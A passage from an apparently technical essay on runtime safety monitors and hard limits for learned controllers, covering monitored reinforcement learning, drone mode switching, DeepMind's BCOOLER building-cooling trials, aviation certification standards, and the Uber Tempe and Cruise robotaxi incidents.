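They proved that when the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe, even during training. They tested the method with Q-learning, which builds up a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. The task was simulated cruise control, in which a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting states:

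| Training | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors eliminated crashes, as the theorem implies, but the theorem also allows a car to drop back forever. Fulton and Platzer report that the monitored learner fell behind significantly less often than the unmonitored one, but in their figures it lost the car ahead more than five times as often. It followed steadily from more starting states, but still from fewer than 4% of them.

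They then made reality differ from the model by moving the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. The monitored controllers crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, depending on the length of training, while those trained without monitors crashed from more than 10,000. In another version, the learner earned a reward for returning to behaviour consistent with the model. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 at the highest level of disturbance and from 3 to 2 at the lowest. These differences are too small to show much without repeated trials.

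Step 3 is the most debatable part of the design. If the model is wrong, the proof that the permitted actions are safe no longer applies, so there is a case for lifting the restriction, much as an Airbus drops its protections when its data is unreliable. But the forbidden actions haven't been proved safe either, and an untrained learner might choose any of them. ModelPlex responds to the same event with a fail-safe action, which seems a better default for a real car unless the model is wrong about the brakes.

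Fulton later criticised rewarding a return to modelled behaviour. In the 2020 paper, he and his colleagues call it not particularly principled, though it seems to work for small, occasional errors. They would prefer the system to work out why its prediction failed, correct the model and derive new limits with a new proof. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* provides part of this, a method for updating the model that preserves the proof when several models of the environment might apply.

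Fulton and colleagues also found that penalising a learner for attempting forbidden actions lowered its performance and failed to steer it away from unsafe states. This conflicts with the docking experiments, in which penalties were the most reliable way to teach a network the limits. The effect of penalties may depend on the task, since Fulton's learner used images while the docking networks used measured positions.

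### When a machine may change mode

A safety theorem applies only to a system that meets the theorem's starting condition. A mode change counts as a new start, so it is safe only if the system's current state is already in the new mode's safe set. If it isn't, the system has to slow down first, delay the change or refuse it.

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s over open ground towards a building site, where the limit is 5 m/s. It can brake at 3 m/s². Slowing to 5 m/s takes 5 seconds, and at an average of 12.5 m/s the drone covers 62.5 m in that time. If the software changes mode at the edge of the site, the drone breaks the new limit for the next 62.5 m, even if the proof for the slower mode is sound.

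To slow down before it reaches the site, the drone needs an extra speed limit in its open-ground mode, v = √(25 + 6d), where d is the distance to the site. This allows 16.3 m/s at 40 m and 12.0 m/s at 20 m. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act would add 4 m to the 62.5 m braking distance.

The software can delay a mode change when nothing outside the machine forces it. For example, a drone approaching its charging station can keep its transit limits until it is slow enough for docking mode. The software should refuse when an operator requests something impossible. If the drone is 30 m from the site at 20 m/s and the operator sends a new route through it, the drone would still reach the site at 14.8 m/s under full braking. The software should reject the route and, if there is room, turn the drone away.

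But sometimes the hazard comes to the machine, as when people walk onto the open ground below the drone. The drone should slow to 5 m/s immediately, but it needs 5 seconds to do so. Refusing the change of mode would not make anyone safer. Designers have to set the open-ground speed limit in advance, low enough that the drone can slow to 5 m/s within the warning time they can count on. With two seconds' warning, that limit is 11 m/s. While the drone is slowing, its display should show that it is slowing, because a message that the 5 m/s limit is active would be false.

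In *Towards Formal Verification of Freeway Traffic Control* (2012), Mitsch, Loos and Platzer studied a similar problem on the road. In their model, a traffic centre varies the speed limit and responds to incidents, and cars adapt their speed. They identified safe ranges for the main design parameters and verified the result with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. ModelPlex later generated a controller monitor from this work in about 2 seconds.

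### Why alternating between safe modes can be unsafe

Two modes that each keep a machine within its limits can still be dangerous when the machine switches between them, because each mode's proof assumes that the mode stays active. Suppose a drone has to hover within 1.5 m of a point. In firm mode, it corrects its position with an acceleration of 4 m/s² per metre of displacement. In gentle mode, for fragile loads, a limit holds the correction to 1 m/s² per metre. Slight damping makes swings die out eventually in both modes. If the drone starts at rest 1 m from the point and stays in one mode, it never gets farther away.

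If the drone starts in firm mode, it passes the point at about 2 m/s. If the mode changes to gentle at that moment, the weaker correction lets the drone travel almost 2 m before it turns back, which breaks the limit. If firm mode returns as the drone turns back, it passes the point at almost 4 m/s, and changing to gentle mode again at the point lets it travel almost 4 m. Each pair of changes roughly doubles the swing.

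The mode-switching rule prevents this. In gentle mode, a drone passing the point stays within 1.5 m only if its speed is no more than about 1.5 m/s. At 2 m/s it is outside that mode's safe set, so the software has to refuse the change. The software could safely allow the change a moment later, when the drone is at rest at the end of its swing. If the software applies the rule at every change, the machine is always in the safe set of its current mode, however many times the mode changes.

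Designers can instead set a minimum time in each mode, long enough for the swings to fade. This is simpler because the software doesn't have to check the state at each change, but it could keep the machine in the wrong mode during an emergency.

### Building the safe set from the robot's surroundings

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues set limits that depend on the surroundings rather than on a few named modes. Their wheeled robot, designed for city tasks such as parcel delivery, has to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The limits vary with the path's curvature, which affects how large an error a backup controller can correct.

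Before the robot is in use, engineers divide the range of curvatures into narrow bands. For each band, software calculates the position and heading errors from which a backup can return the robot to its path without the position error exceeding 1 m. The calculation took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During operation, the robot estimates which bands it could meet before a recovery is complete, and counts a state as safe only if it is safe in all of those bands. The resulting set of safe states is at least as large as one that covers every possible curvature, so the learned controller can keep control for longer. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond cycle.

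The robot has two backups. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one usually finishes sooner, so the software can start with one and switch to the other. It switches only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so it can't alternate between them forever.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safe-set calculation, the robot stayed within 1 m despite three seconds of reversed steering. The real robot did much worse when the monitor looked only one cycle ahead, and once strayed more than 11 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors, so the team had the monitor look further ahead. The table gives the number of interventions in which the robot exceeded 1 m, out of all interventions, on circular paths of three curvatures:

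| How far ahead the monitor looked | Slower backup | Faster backup | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10 of 16 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 of 24 | 14 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0 of 41 | 0 of 45 | 3 of 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 of 25 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 24 |

With a half-second lookahead, each backup was safe alone, but the combination failed three times. Jäger and colleagues trace the failures to switching directly to the faster backup during a recovery, though three failures are too few to be conclusive. They chose the longer lookahead by experiment, so the guarantee on the real robot depends partly on testing.

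They then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving, steer the robot around a city course with a lookahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path and needed about one short intervention per run, not counting those at the start and finish.

The proof also appears to have a gap. Jäger and colleagues argue that a state in the safe sets of all the bands ahead remains safe when the curvature moves from one band to another. But they calculated each set with the curvature staying within one band until the robot has recovered. A robot that starts in the sets for both a left and a right bend could spend a second on the left bend and leave the set for the right one. They could close the gap by repeating the calculation with a curvature that changes between bands. The simulated paths mixed curvatures without any violations, so the gap may not matter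 for this robot.

### What happens when the mode is wrong

An operator can set the mode by hand, a traffic centre can transmit it, or software can infer it from sensors. In every case, the guarantee covers only the limits of the mode the monitor has received. Suppose a position error leaves the drone in open-ground mode above the building site. It flies at 20 m/s, every command is within that mode's limit, and the drone moves exactly as the model predicts. Even a model monitor would miss the error, because it checks the drone's motion and not the choice of limits.

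Someone who could falsify the signal could remove a limit by announcing a more permissive mode, or slow the machine drastically by announcing a stricter one. They could also alternate between modes to build up a swing like the hovering drone's. If the monitor applies the switching rule to every change, whatever its source, the alternation can't take the drone beyond 1.5 m. But the rule doesn't stop an attacker from keeping the machine in the wrong mode, so messages from outside also need authentication.

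When several modes are plausible, the cautious approach is to enforce all their limits, as Jäger and colleagues do with curvature. A drone whose position is uncertain would be limited to 5 m/s. This approach fails when the limits conflict, as when docking requires contact that transit forbids. Designers can then require independent evidence for a mode, for example by allowing docking only when a separate sensor measures that the station is within a metre.

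Estimating the context involves a similar trade-off. Jäger and colleagues estimate the curvature of their robot's path by fitting a circle to nearby points on it. Using many points can miss a sharp bend, which makes the calculated safe set too large, while using few lets noise trigger needless interventions. They used many points on the real robot, accepting more risk of a missed bend to reduce needless interventions.

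A learned component that sets the mode also chooses its own limits, which defeats the purpose of a hard limit. In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a division of labour that would avoid this. A foundation model (a large general-purpose network, such as a language model) may draft monitors and safety constraints from written requirements, but a separate tool, such as a theorem prover, must check each draft before it is used. If a draft fails, the model receives the tool's counterexample and tries again. Zheng and colleagues also propose that components report "unknown" when their inputs are unreliable. A monitor could respond to such a report with stricter limits.

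Formal checking could establish that a drafted limit of 5 m/s contradicts no other limit and that the drone has room to slow down, but not that the site manager wanted 5 m/s. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent specification can miss the intended requirement, and they allow for human review. They report no experiments on how often drafts would pass the checks.

### Evidence for aviation certification

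Aviation has no single certification regime for a learned controller behind a monitor. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from the European and US aviation regulators and a joint process standard that the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE were still developing. The regulators' documents are concept papers and roadmaps, which indicate what the regulators expect but don't settle what they will accept. Grosvenor and colleagues interpret them as agreeing that a learned component needs an independently designed monitor, hard constraints and human supervision. Their company builds a system of this kind, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

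The monitor itself is conventional software, which existing standards cover. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement through the code to its tests, and requires more evidence where a failure would be more serious. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows developers to replace some tests with proofs if they justify the method. ASTM F3269 specifically covers run time assurance, and describes how developers can use a trusted monitor and recovery function to bound a complex function that they cannot assure by the usual means.

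A proof about a model is only part of the evidence, because developers also have to show that the code matches the proved formula. Mitsch and Platzer left the translation into machine code for later work, and Platzer reports that researchers have since produced verified executables with a chain of theorem provers. Developers also need flight tests to check that the drone brakes at 3 m/s². The mode signal needs evidence as strong as the monitor's, because an error in either can cause the system to enforce the wrong limit.

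## A learned controller for building cooling, with limits requested by facility managers

A theorem prover can confirm that a limit contradicts no other limit, but someone has to state the limit first. This proved difficult when DeepMind and Google put a learned controller called BCOOLER in charge of the cooling plants at two commercial sites and asked the people who ran them what it must not do. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is an early field record of the work. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A conventional controller from Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, ran each plant whenever BCOOLER did not.

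A plant of this kind circulates chilled water through the building to absorb heat from the air. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second loop of water, and outdoor cooling towers release it by evaporation. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes how such plants are usually controlled. The building management system chooses setpoints, which are target values for temperatures, pressures and flows, and simple low-level controllers adjust the machinery to reach them. Trane's controller chose setpoints using hand-written rules. BCOOLER replaced those rules but left the low-level controllers in place.

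### How BCOOLER chooses

Every five minutes, BCOOLER recommends 12 values, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller (40 to 52°F, or about 4 to 11°C) and the number of pumps to run. Even with only four options for each continuous setting, there would be about 10 million combinations, and BCOOLER has about a minute to decide. It does so as follows:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations that satisfy every limit on actions. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
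2. For each one, ten neural networks predict the plant's power use and 24 sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discards any combination that the networks predict will break a limit on a reading. For an upper limit, it first adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions, a measure of how much they disagree, to their average.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power, again after adding the standard deviation.

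Suppose the water supplied to the building must stay at or below 45°F, and only three combinations are left after step 1:

| Combination | Warmest supply water predicted | With standard deviation | Power predicted | With standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0°F | 44.3°F | 410 kW | 420 kW |
| B | 44.3°F | 44.7°F | 395 kW | 435 kW |
| C | 44.7°F | 45.2°F | 380 kW | 390 kW |

C would use the least power, but BCOOLER discards it because 45.2°F is over the limit. It then ranks A above B because the networks' predictions of B's power use differ so much. In about 5% of cycles, BCOOLER explores instead, favouring promising combinations for which the networks' predictions differ widely. It would then probably try B, but would still discard C.

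The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the networks could learn only from the plants' records. These grew by about 300 a day, and the team retrained the networks daily.

### Limits on actions and limits on readings

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future readings, but it could guarantee only the limits on actions. One such limit might require chiller 1's setpoint not to exceed 42°F. Software can check this before it sends anything, so no recommendation can break the limit, however bad the networks' predictions are. A limit on a reading might require the supply water to stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. The water's temperature depends on the weather, the people in the building and the state of the equipment, so BCOOLER keeps to this limit only if its prediction is right.

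The 59 limits on actions are therefore hard limits. The other 24 are more difficult to classify. BCOOLER treats them as absolute when it filters its options, but the team accepted small violations in practice. They could not guarantee a hard limit on a future reading. They also considered soft limits, with a penalty for each violation, but found it very difficult to get anyone to say how large the penalties should be.

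In a Simplex architecture, the monitor is simple and trusted. Here, neural networks do the monitor's job for the 24 readings, and early versions performed poorly. The conventional controller had made much the same choices every day, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the actions and predict from conditions alone. Such a network would predict the same water temperature for every combination of actions, so step 3 would keep all of them or none. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this problem because the networks predicted the old records well.

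The team found the fault with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, they moved a chiller's setpoint by half a degree and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. They improved the networks by choosing the inputs for each prediction by hand. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much.

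The allowance for uncertainty helps, but it doesn't bound the error, because ten networks trained on the same records can all make similar wrong predictions.

People can easily mistake a limit on an action for a limit on an outcome. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in a house where a fixed rule barred setpoints below 17°C, whatever the controllers chose. According to the paper, this ensured that the house never fell to unsafe temperatures, but the rule guaranteed only the setpoint. If the heating broke down, the house could get very cold even with the thermostat set to 20°C.

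### Mechanical and free cooling

Some plants have two modes, each with its own settings and limits. In mechanical cooling, the chillers' compressors cool the water. In free cooling, the outside air is cold enough for the plant to cool the water without the compressors.

BCOOLER recommended all 12 values in every mode, and the plant used only those relevant to its current mode. During mechanical cooling, for instance, the target temperature for free cooling had no effect. This kept the software simpler than building a controller for each mode would have, and it should also mean a sensible value is ready when the mode changes. One drawback is that operators can't tell from the list of recommendations alone which ones have any effect.

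BCOOLER could also decide when to change mode, and therefore which limits applied to it. This makes the rule that a machine may enter a mode only from within that mode's safe set more important. The building management system reduced the risk because it ran its own safety checks on every recommendation and could alter the recommendation before it reached the equipment.

To protect the chillers, one limit barred them from turning on or off more than once every two hours. When one was turned off, the remaining chillers had to handle whatever heat arrived in the next two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they couldn't predict whether the remaining chillers would be enough. The team therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers to run, based on expert advice and past data, and left the other settings to the networks.

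### Returning control to the conventional controller

The conventional controller ran each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept BCOOLER's recommendations. Control could go back in several ways:

| What happened | Who or what returned control |
|---|---|
| BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount | Software, automatically |
| BCOOLER found no permitted action, because of a software fault or conflicting limits | Software, automatically |
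| The DeepMind team or Trane was uncomfortable with a recommendation | Either of them, by hand |

Trane had to flip the switch again to readmit BCOOLER. This latched design suited the failures that occurred, because contradictory limits and broken sensors persist until someone fixes them. Automatic readmission might have switched control back and forth all day. The team discovered some faulty sensor data only when they noticed that BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

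Switching back to the conventional controller after a violation comes too late to prevent it. That would be unacceptable for an aircraft, but a building warms up slowly, and a slightly warm shop does little harm. A more serious weakness is that nobody had shown that the conventional controller could keep the plant within the limits either. It also broke some of them, so switching to it did not always end a violation. Its main advantage as a backup was that the managers already knew and trusted it.

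### Turning a manager's judgement into formulas

Most of the 83 limits came from discussions with Trane and the facility managers, and others came from the team's earlier experience. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation. It was much harder for them to list every such problem in advance in mathematical form, which they had never had to do before.

Facility managers had not needed to state these limits before, because hand-written rules already contain many of them implicitly. When a controller can choose any value, someone has to specify the acceptable range. For example, Luo and colleagues show a period in which the conventional controller kept the setpoint for the water from the cooling towers constant, so nobody had to decide how cold that water could safely get. BCOOLER often chose a lower setpoint, because colder water saves more power in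 the chillers than the towers use to cool it further.

The resulting formulas could be complicated. Luo and colleagues give this one, in which t is a measured temperature and the other letters stand for readings or for values that the managers chose:

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o − l₂))))

They don't explain its purpose, but it could express a fairly ordinary request. Suppose t is the temperature of the supply water and o is the temperature outdoors. A manager wants the water at 50°F when it is 60°F outside, falling steadily to 44°F when it is 80°F outside. The manager allows three degrees of leeway, but never wants the water above 52°F. With these values, the formula gives:

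| Outdoor temperature | Highest supply water temperature allowed |
|---|---|
| 60°F | 52°F |
| 70°F | 50°F |
| 80°F | 47°F |
| 90°F | 47°F |

Few managers could write the formula, but most could check the table, which is a good reason to show them one. (Researchers have since tried to translate constraints stated in plain words into logic automatically, mainly for robots.)

A limit can have the correct formula and still use the wrong numbers. Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the limits. A 45°F limit on the supply water had a subtler problem, because the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned this difference from the data and set the chiller to 47°F so that the supply sensor read 45°F.

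Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did satisfy the formula. Whether it did what the manager intended depends on which sensor was right. If the supply sensor was reading 2°F too low, the building was getting water at 47°F. An operator who saw a setpoint of 47°F next to a limit of 45°F might also have thought BCOOLER was breaking the limit and switched it off.

### Two reasonable limits that leave no permitted action

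On several occasions, BCOOLER had no actions left after filtering. Luo and colleagues don't print the limits that clashed, but it is easy to construct a case. Suppose two people ask for these:

- The plant engineer wants a chiller's setpoint to change by no more than 1°F in each five-minute cycle, to avoid straining the equipment.
- The clinic's manager wants the setpoint at 44°F or below from 8:00, when patients arrive.

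Overnight the setpoint is 48°F. At both 7:55 and 8:00, the engineer's limit permits 47 to 49°F. The clinic's limit does not yet apply at 7:55, but at 8:00 it requires 44°F or less. No setting then satisfies both limits, so BCOOLER cannot recommend one and the conventional controller takes back control.

Both requests are sensible, and they are compatible for almost the whole day. A check at noon, with the setpoint at 44°F, would have found no conflict. The limits conflict because one of them changes suddenly, as the speed limit did for the drone approaching a building site, and the solution is similar. The clinic's limit can tighten in steps beforehand, to 47°F at 7:45, 46°F at 7:50 and 45°F at 7:55, so that the setpoint can reach 44°F on time.

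That is only one possible solution. The engineer might explain that the limit exists to stop the setpoint from swinging up and down all day, and that one large step in the morning would do no harm. Or the clinic's manager might accept 44°F by 8:15. Software can detect that the limits conflict, but only the engineer and the manager know which one can be relaxed.

Three or more limits can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose the cooling towers need at least 3,000 gallons of water a minute, no pump may carry more than 1,400, and maintenance leaves only two pumps available. Two pumps can carry at most 2,800 gallons a minute, so the three requirements cannot all be met, although any two of them can.

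With 59 limits on actions, there are 1,711 pairs and 32,509 groups of three, so nobody would find every conflict by reading the list. When BCOOLER produced no action, the team traced the problem to a particular set of limits and worked with Trane to fix it. Software can trace such conflicts with a standard method. It removes each limit in turn and puts it back only if its removal makes an action possible. After 59 checks, only limits that contribute to the conflict remain.

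The list can be empty even when the managers' limits don't conflict. In unfamiliar conditions, the networks' predictions may differ so much that the allowance for uncertainty rules out every option. BCOOLER also tests only a sample of the possible actions, and may miss the few that would pass. Asking the managers to relax a limit would be the wrong response to either problem, so a useful message to the operator would have to show whether two limits conflict or the predictions are too uncertain.

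### Finding limits that are too strict, and limits that are missing

The team found other limits that were too strict by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the conventional controller's. Several times, the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the limits.

This seems a sensible way to correct a list that people wrote from memory. A limit is probably a mistake if it forbids something the plant has done for years without trouble. But the conventional controller's record covers only the combinations of settings it used. A pump speed that is harmless with two chillers running might be harmful with one. Engineers need to know why somebody asked for a limit before they relax it.

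Both methods share a larger weakness in that they only find limits that are too strict. Such a limit soon results in an empty list or a lost saving. When a limit is missing, BCOOLER does what the limit would have forbidden, and nobody finds out until a manager notices or something breaks. The manual off switch was therefore useful here as well as in emergencies. The DeepMind team or Trane could use it to stop BCOOLER when a recommendation looked wrong but broke no written limit, and each such occasion could show them which limit to add.

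Engineers could do some of this work before a trial by testing a proposed limit on an action against each of the roughly 8,600 situations in a month of five-minute records. They could then show the manager how often the limit would have left no permitted action or barred the action actually taken. In the clinic example, they would find a conflict at 8:00 on every working day.

They could also ask managers to rank the limits. The attempt to set penalties showed that it is hard to say how many kilowatts a degree of comfort is worth, but it is much easier to say that protecting a chiller matters more than comfort in a corridor. With a ranking, like the one in the interface for satellite operators, the software could set aside the least important limit for one cycle instead of giving up control. That limit would no longer be hard, though, and the person who asked for it should know.

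Luo and colleagues call the process time-consuming but necessary. It took place during live trials, so the limits had changed by the end.

### Savings and violations

In three-month trials at two sites, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather. The team ignored the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

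This is a strong design for a field trial. The savings are probably real, and an average plant might save more, because Trane's controller had been tuned in preparation for the trials. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near its maximum and the controller has fewer options. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a whole summer might be smaller.

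The paper is less precise about limits. Its introduction says that BCOOLER saved energy while satisfying the system's constraints. Its results, averaged over one of the two trials, show that BCOOLER satisfied the 24 limits on readings most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the conventional controller it replaced. Some of the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. This is a useful result, but it doesn't guarantee that BCOOLER will stay within the limits. The trials were too short for the team to test which of their many adjustments mattered.

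In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field trials of advanced heating and cooling control, and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates. The average cost saving in the reliable trials in commercial buildings was 13%, so BCOOLER's savings are fairly typical. Only 13 of the papers reported the cost of installing and running the controller or discussed related problems. At BCOOLER's two sites, negotiating limits must have been a considerable part of that cost.

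A common error in measuring savings is to control a few rooms and ignore the effect on neighbouring rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a small heated building in which an advanced controller ran one zone. That zone appeared to save $1.83 over five days, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more because it lost heat to the cooler zone, so the true saving was $0.62. BCOOLER controlled a whole plant, so this error doesn't apply. However, the trials counted only the plant's energy. If BCOOLER supplied warmer water, fans elsewhere in the buildings may have used more energy.

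### Buildings and data centres since the trials

Khabbazi and colleagues found that the industry had still not widely adopted controllers like BCOOLER by 2025. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, classes the BCOOLER trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. BCOOLER's method came from Google's data centres, and Chervonyi and colleagues cite a 40% cut in cooling energy there. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted this figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Rawat does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

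*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a commercial data centre where a learned controller ran air-cooling units for a total of 2,000 hours. The controller saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit. It handled limits differently from BCOOLER. During training, it received a penalty that rose smoothly with the temperature of the air reaching the servers. Before weighting, the penalty was 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above it.

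That is a soft limit, because a large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty. Zhan and colleagues report that some other learned methods used less energy on a small test rig with 22 servers but compromised thermal safety. Their own controller ran for 2,000 hours without a violation, which is encouraging but still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one violation about every 670 hours.

Data centres that run AI leave less time for a fallback. According to a press release from the cooling-software company Phaidra (2026), their power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, while conventional liquid-cooling controllers take three to five minutes to respond. The company says that its learned controller responds in under ten seconds and cuts the resulting temperature spikes by 75% to 80%. It is extending the system across the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a cloud provider.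 These are a vendor's claims, but if they are accurate, this deployment will be much larger than BCOOLER's. Switching back to the conventional controller would also help less here than it did in a shopping centre, because that controller is too slow to prevent the spikes.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor in buildings, describes a controller for hotel chilled-water valves that keeps its limits outside the learned part. Whatever the network proposes, a fixed rule lets a valve move by no more than 10 percentage points every five minutes. The rule counts from the last position that anyone commanded, so a change of controller can't make the valve jump. If the measured rate of violations reaches 60%, the software switches the network to shadow mode, in which it makes recommendations that nobody carries out.

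Unlike BCOOLER, the network can regain control without an operator's decision, after at least five hours in shadow mode and once its predicted violation rate is below 40%. The gap between the thresholds for removal and return prevents rapid switching, but both are lenient, since a network with a violation rate of 50% would keep control. The decision to return control also depends on a prediction, which may be wrong for the same reason the network failed. This process has not been tested in practice, because the network has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units.

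## Road vehicles: when stopping is the wrong response

For most machines on the ground, the backup controller just applies the brakes. The cart, the rover and the car approaching a stop sign all counted as safe once they were stationary. Stopping is less reliably safe on a public road, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Accidents and breakdowns involving automated cars from Uber, Cruise and Waymo show what can go wrong when designers are too wary of stopping, choose the wrong alternative to it, or rely on it too heavily.

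### Uber in Tempe: braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

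| Seconds before impact | What the software took her to be | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the SUV's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer around it |
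| 1.2 | A bicycle in the SUV's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The SUV's sensors first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 m away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

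Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If braking within those two limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

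Uber told the investigators that it added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. (NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.)

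Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference, because Uber's second limit also slowed the braking. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 m from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 20. But under the second limit, the brakes needed more than a second to reach that deceleration, and the SUV would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

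### A safeguard that switched off with the mode

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The change of mode therefore removed a limit at the moment an experimental controller took over from a human.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the Volvo's brake module could not prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands. In a Simplex architecture, the switch between the controllers sets that priority. Without such a switch, the designers had to turn one system off, and they turned off the one already in production.

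Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The braking would have started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the benefit came from braking hard rather than from noticing her much earlier.

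With the factory system off, the operator was the only backup, and she received no alert when the system began to suppress braking. An alert at that point might not have been enough, because it would have given her only 1.2 seconds. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she took three seconds to take control. Volvo's warning would have given her about twice as long as an alert at the start of the emergency.

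She had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and the NTSB gives her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticises Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, which is when people tend to lose attention while supervising a system that usually works. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warning and braking systems operate alongside its own. It also changed its software to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision.

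### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong alternative to staying still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the robotaxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly just before it hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

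The car should then have stayed where it was. Instead, the software classified the impact as a side collision and responded by pulling over to the kerb. The car moved forward about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath it, according to Fox Business. Because of an error in its estimated position, the software had also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over would therefore have achieved little even after a real side collision.

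Pulling over is often a sensible fallback. After a minor scrape, it clears the lane and lets passengers get out away from traffic. As on Qantas flight 72, the protective action suited the situation the software had inferred, which was not the real one.

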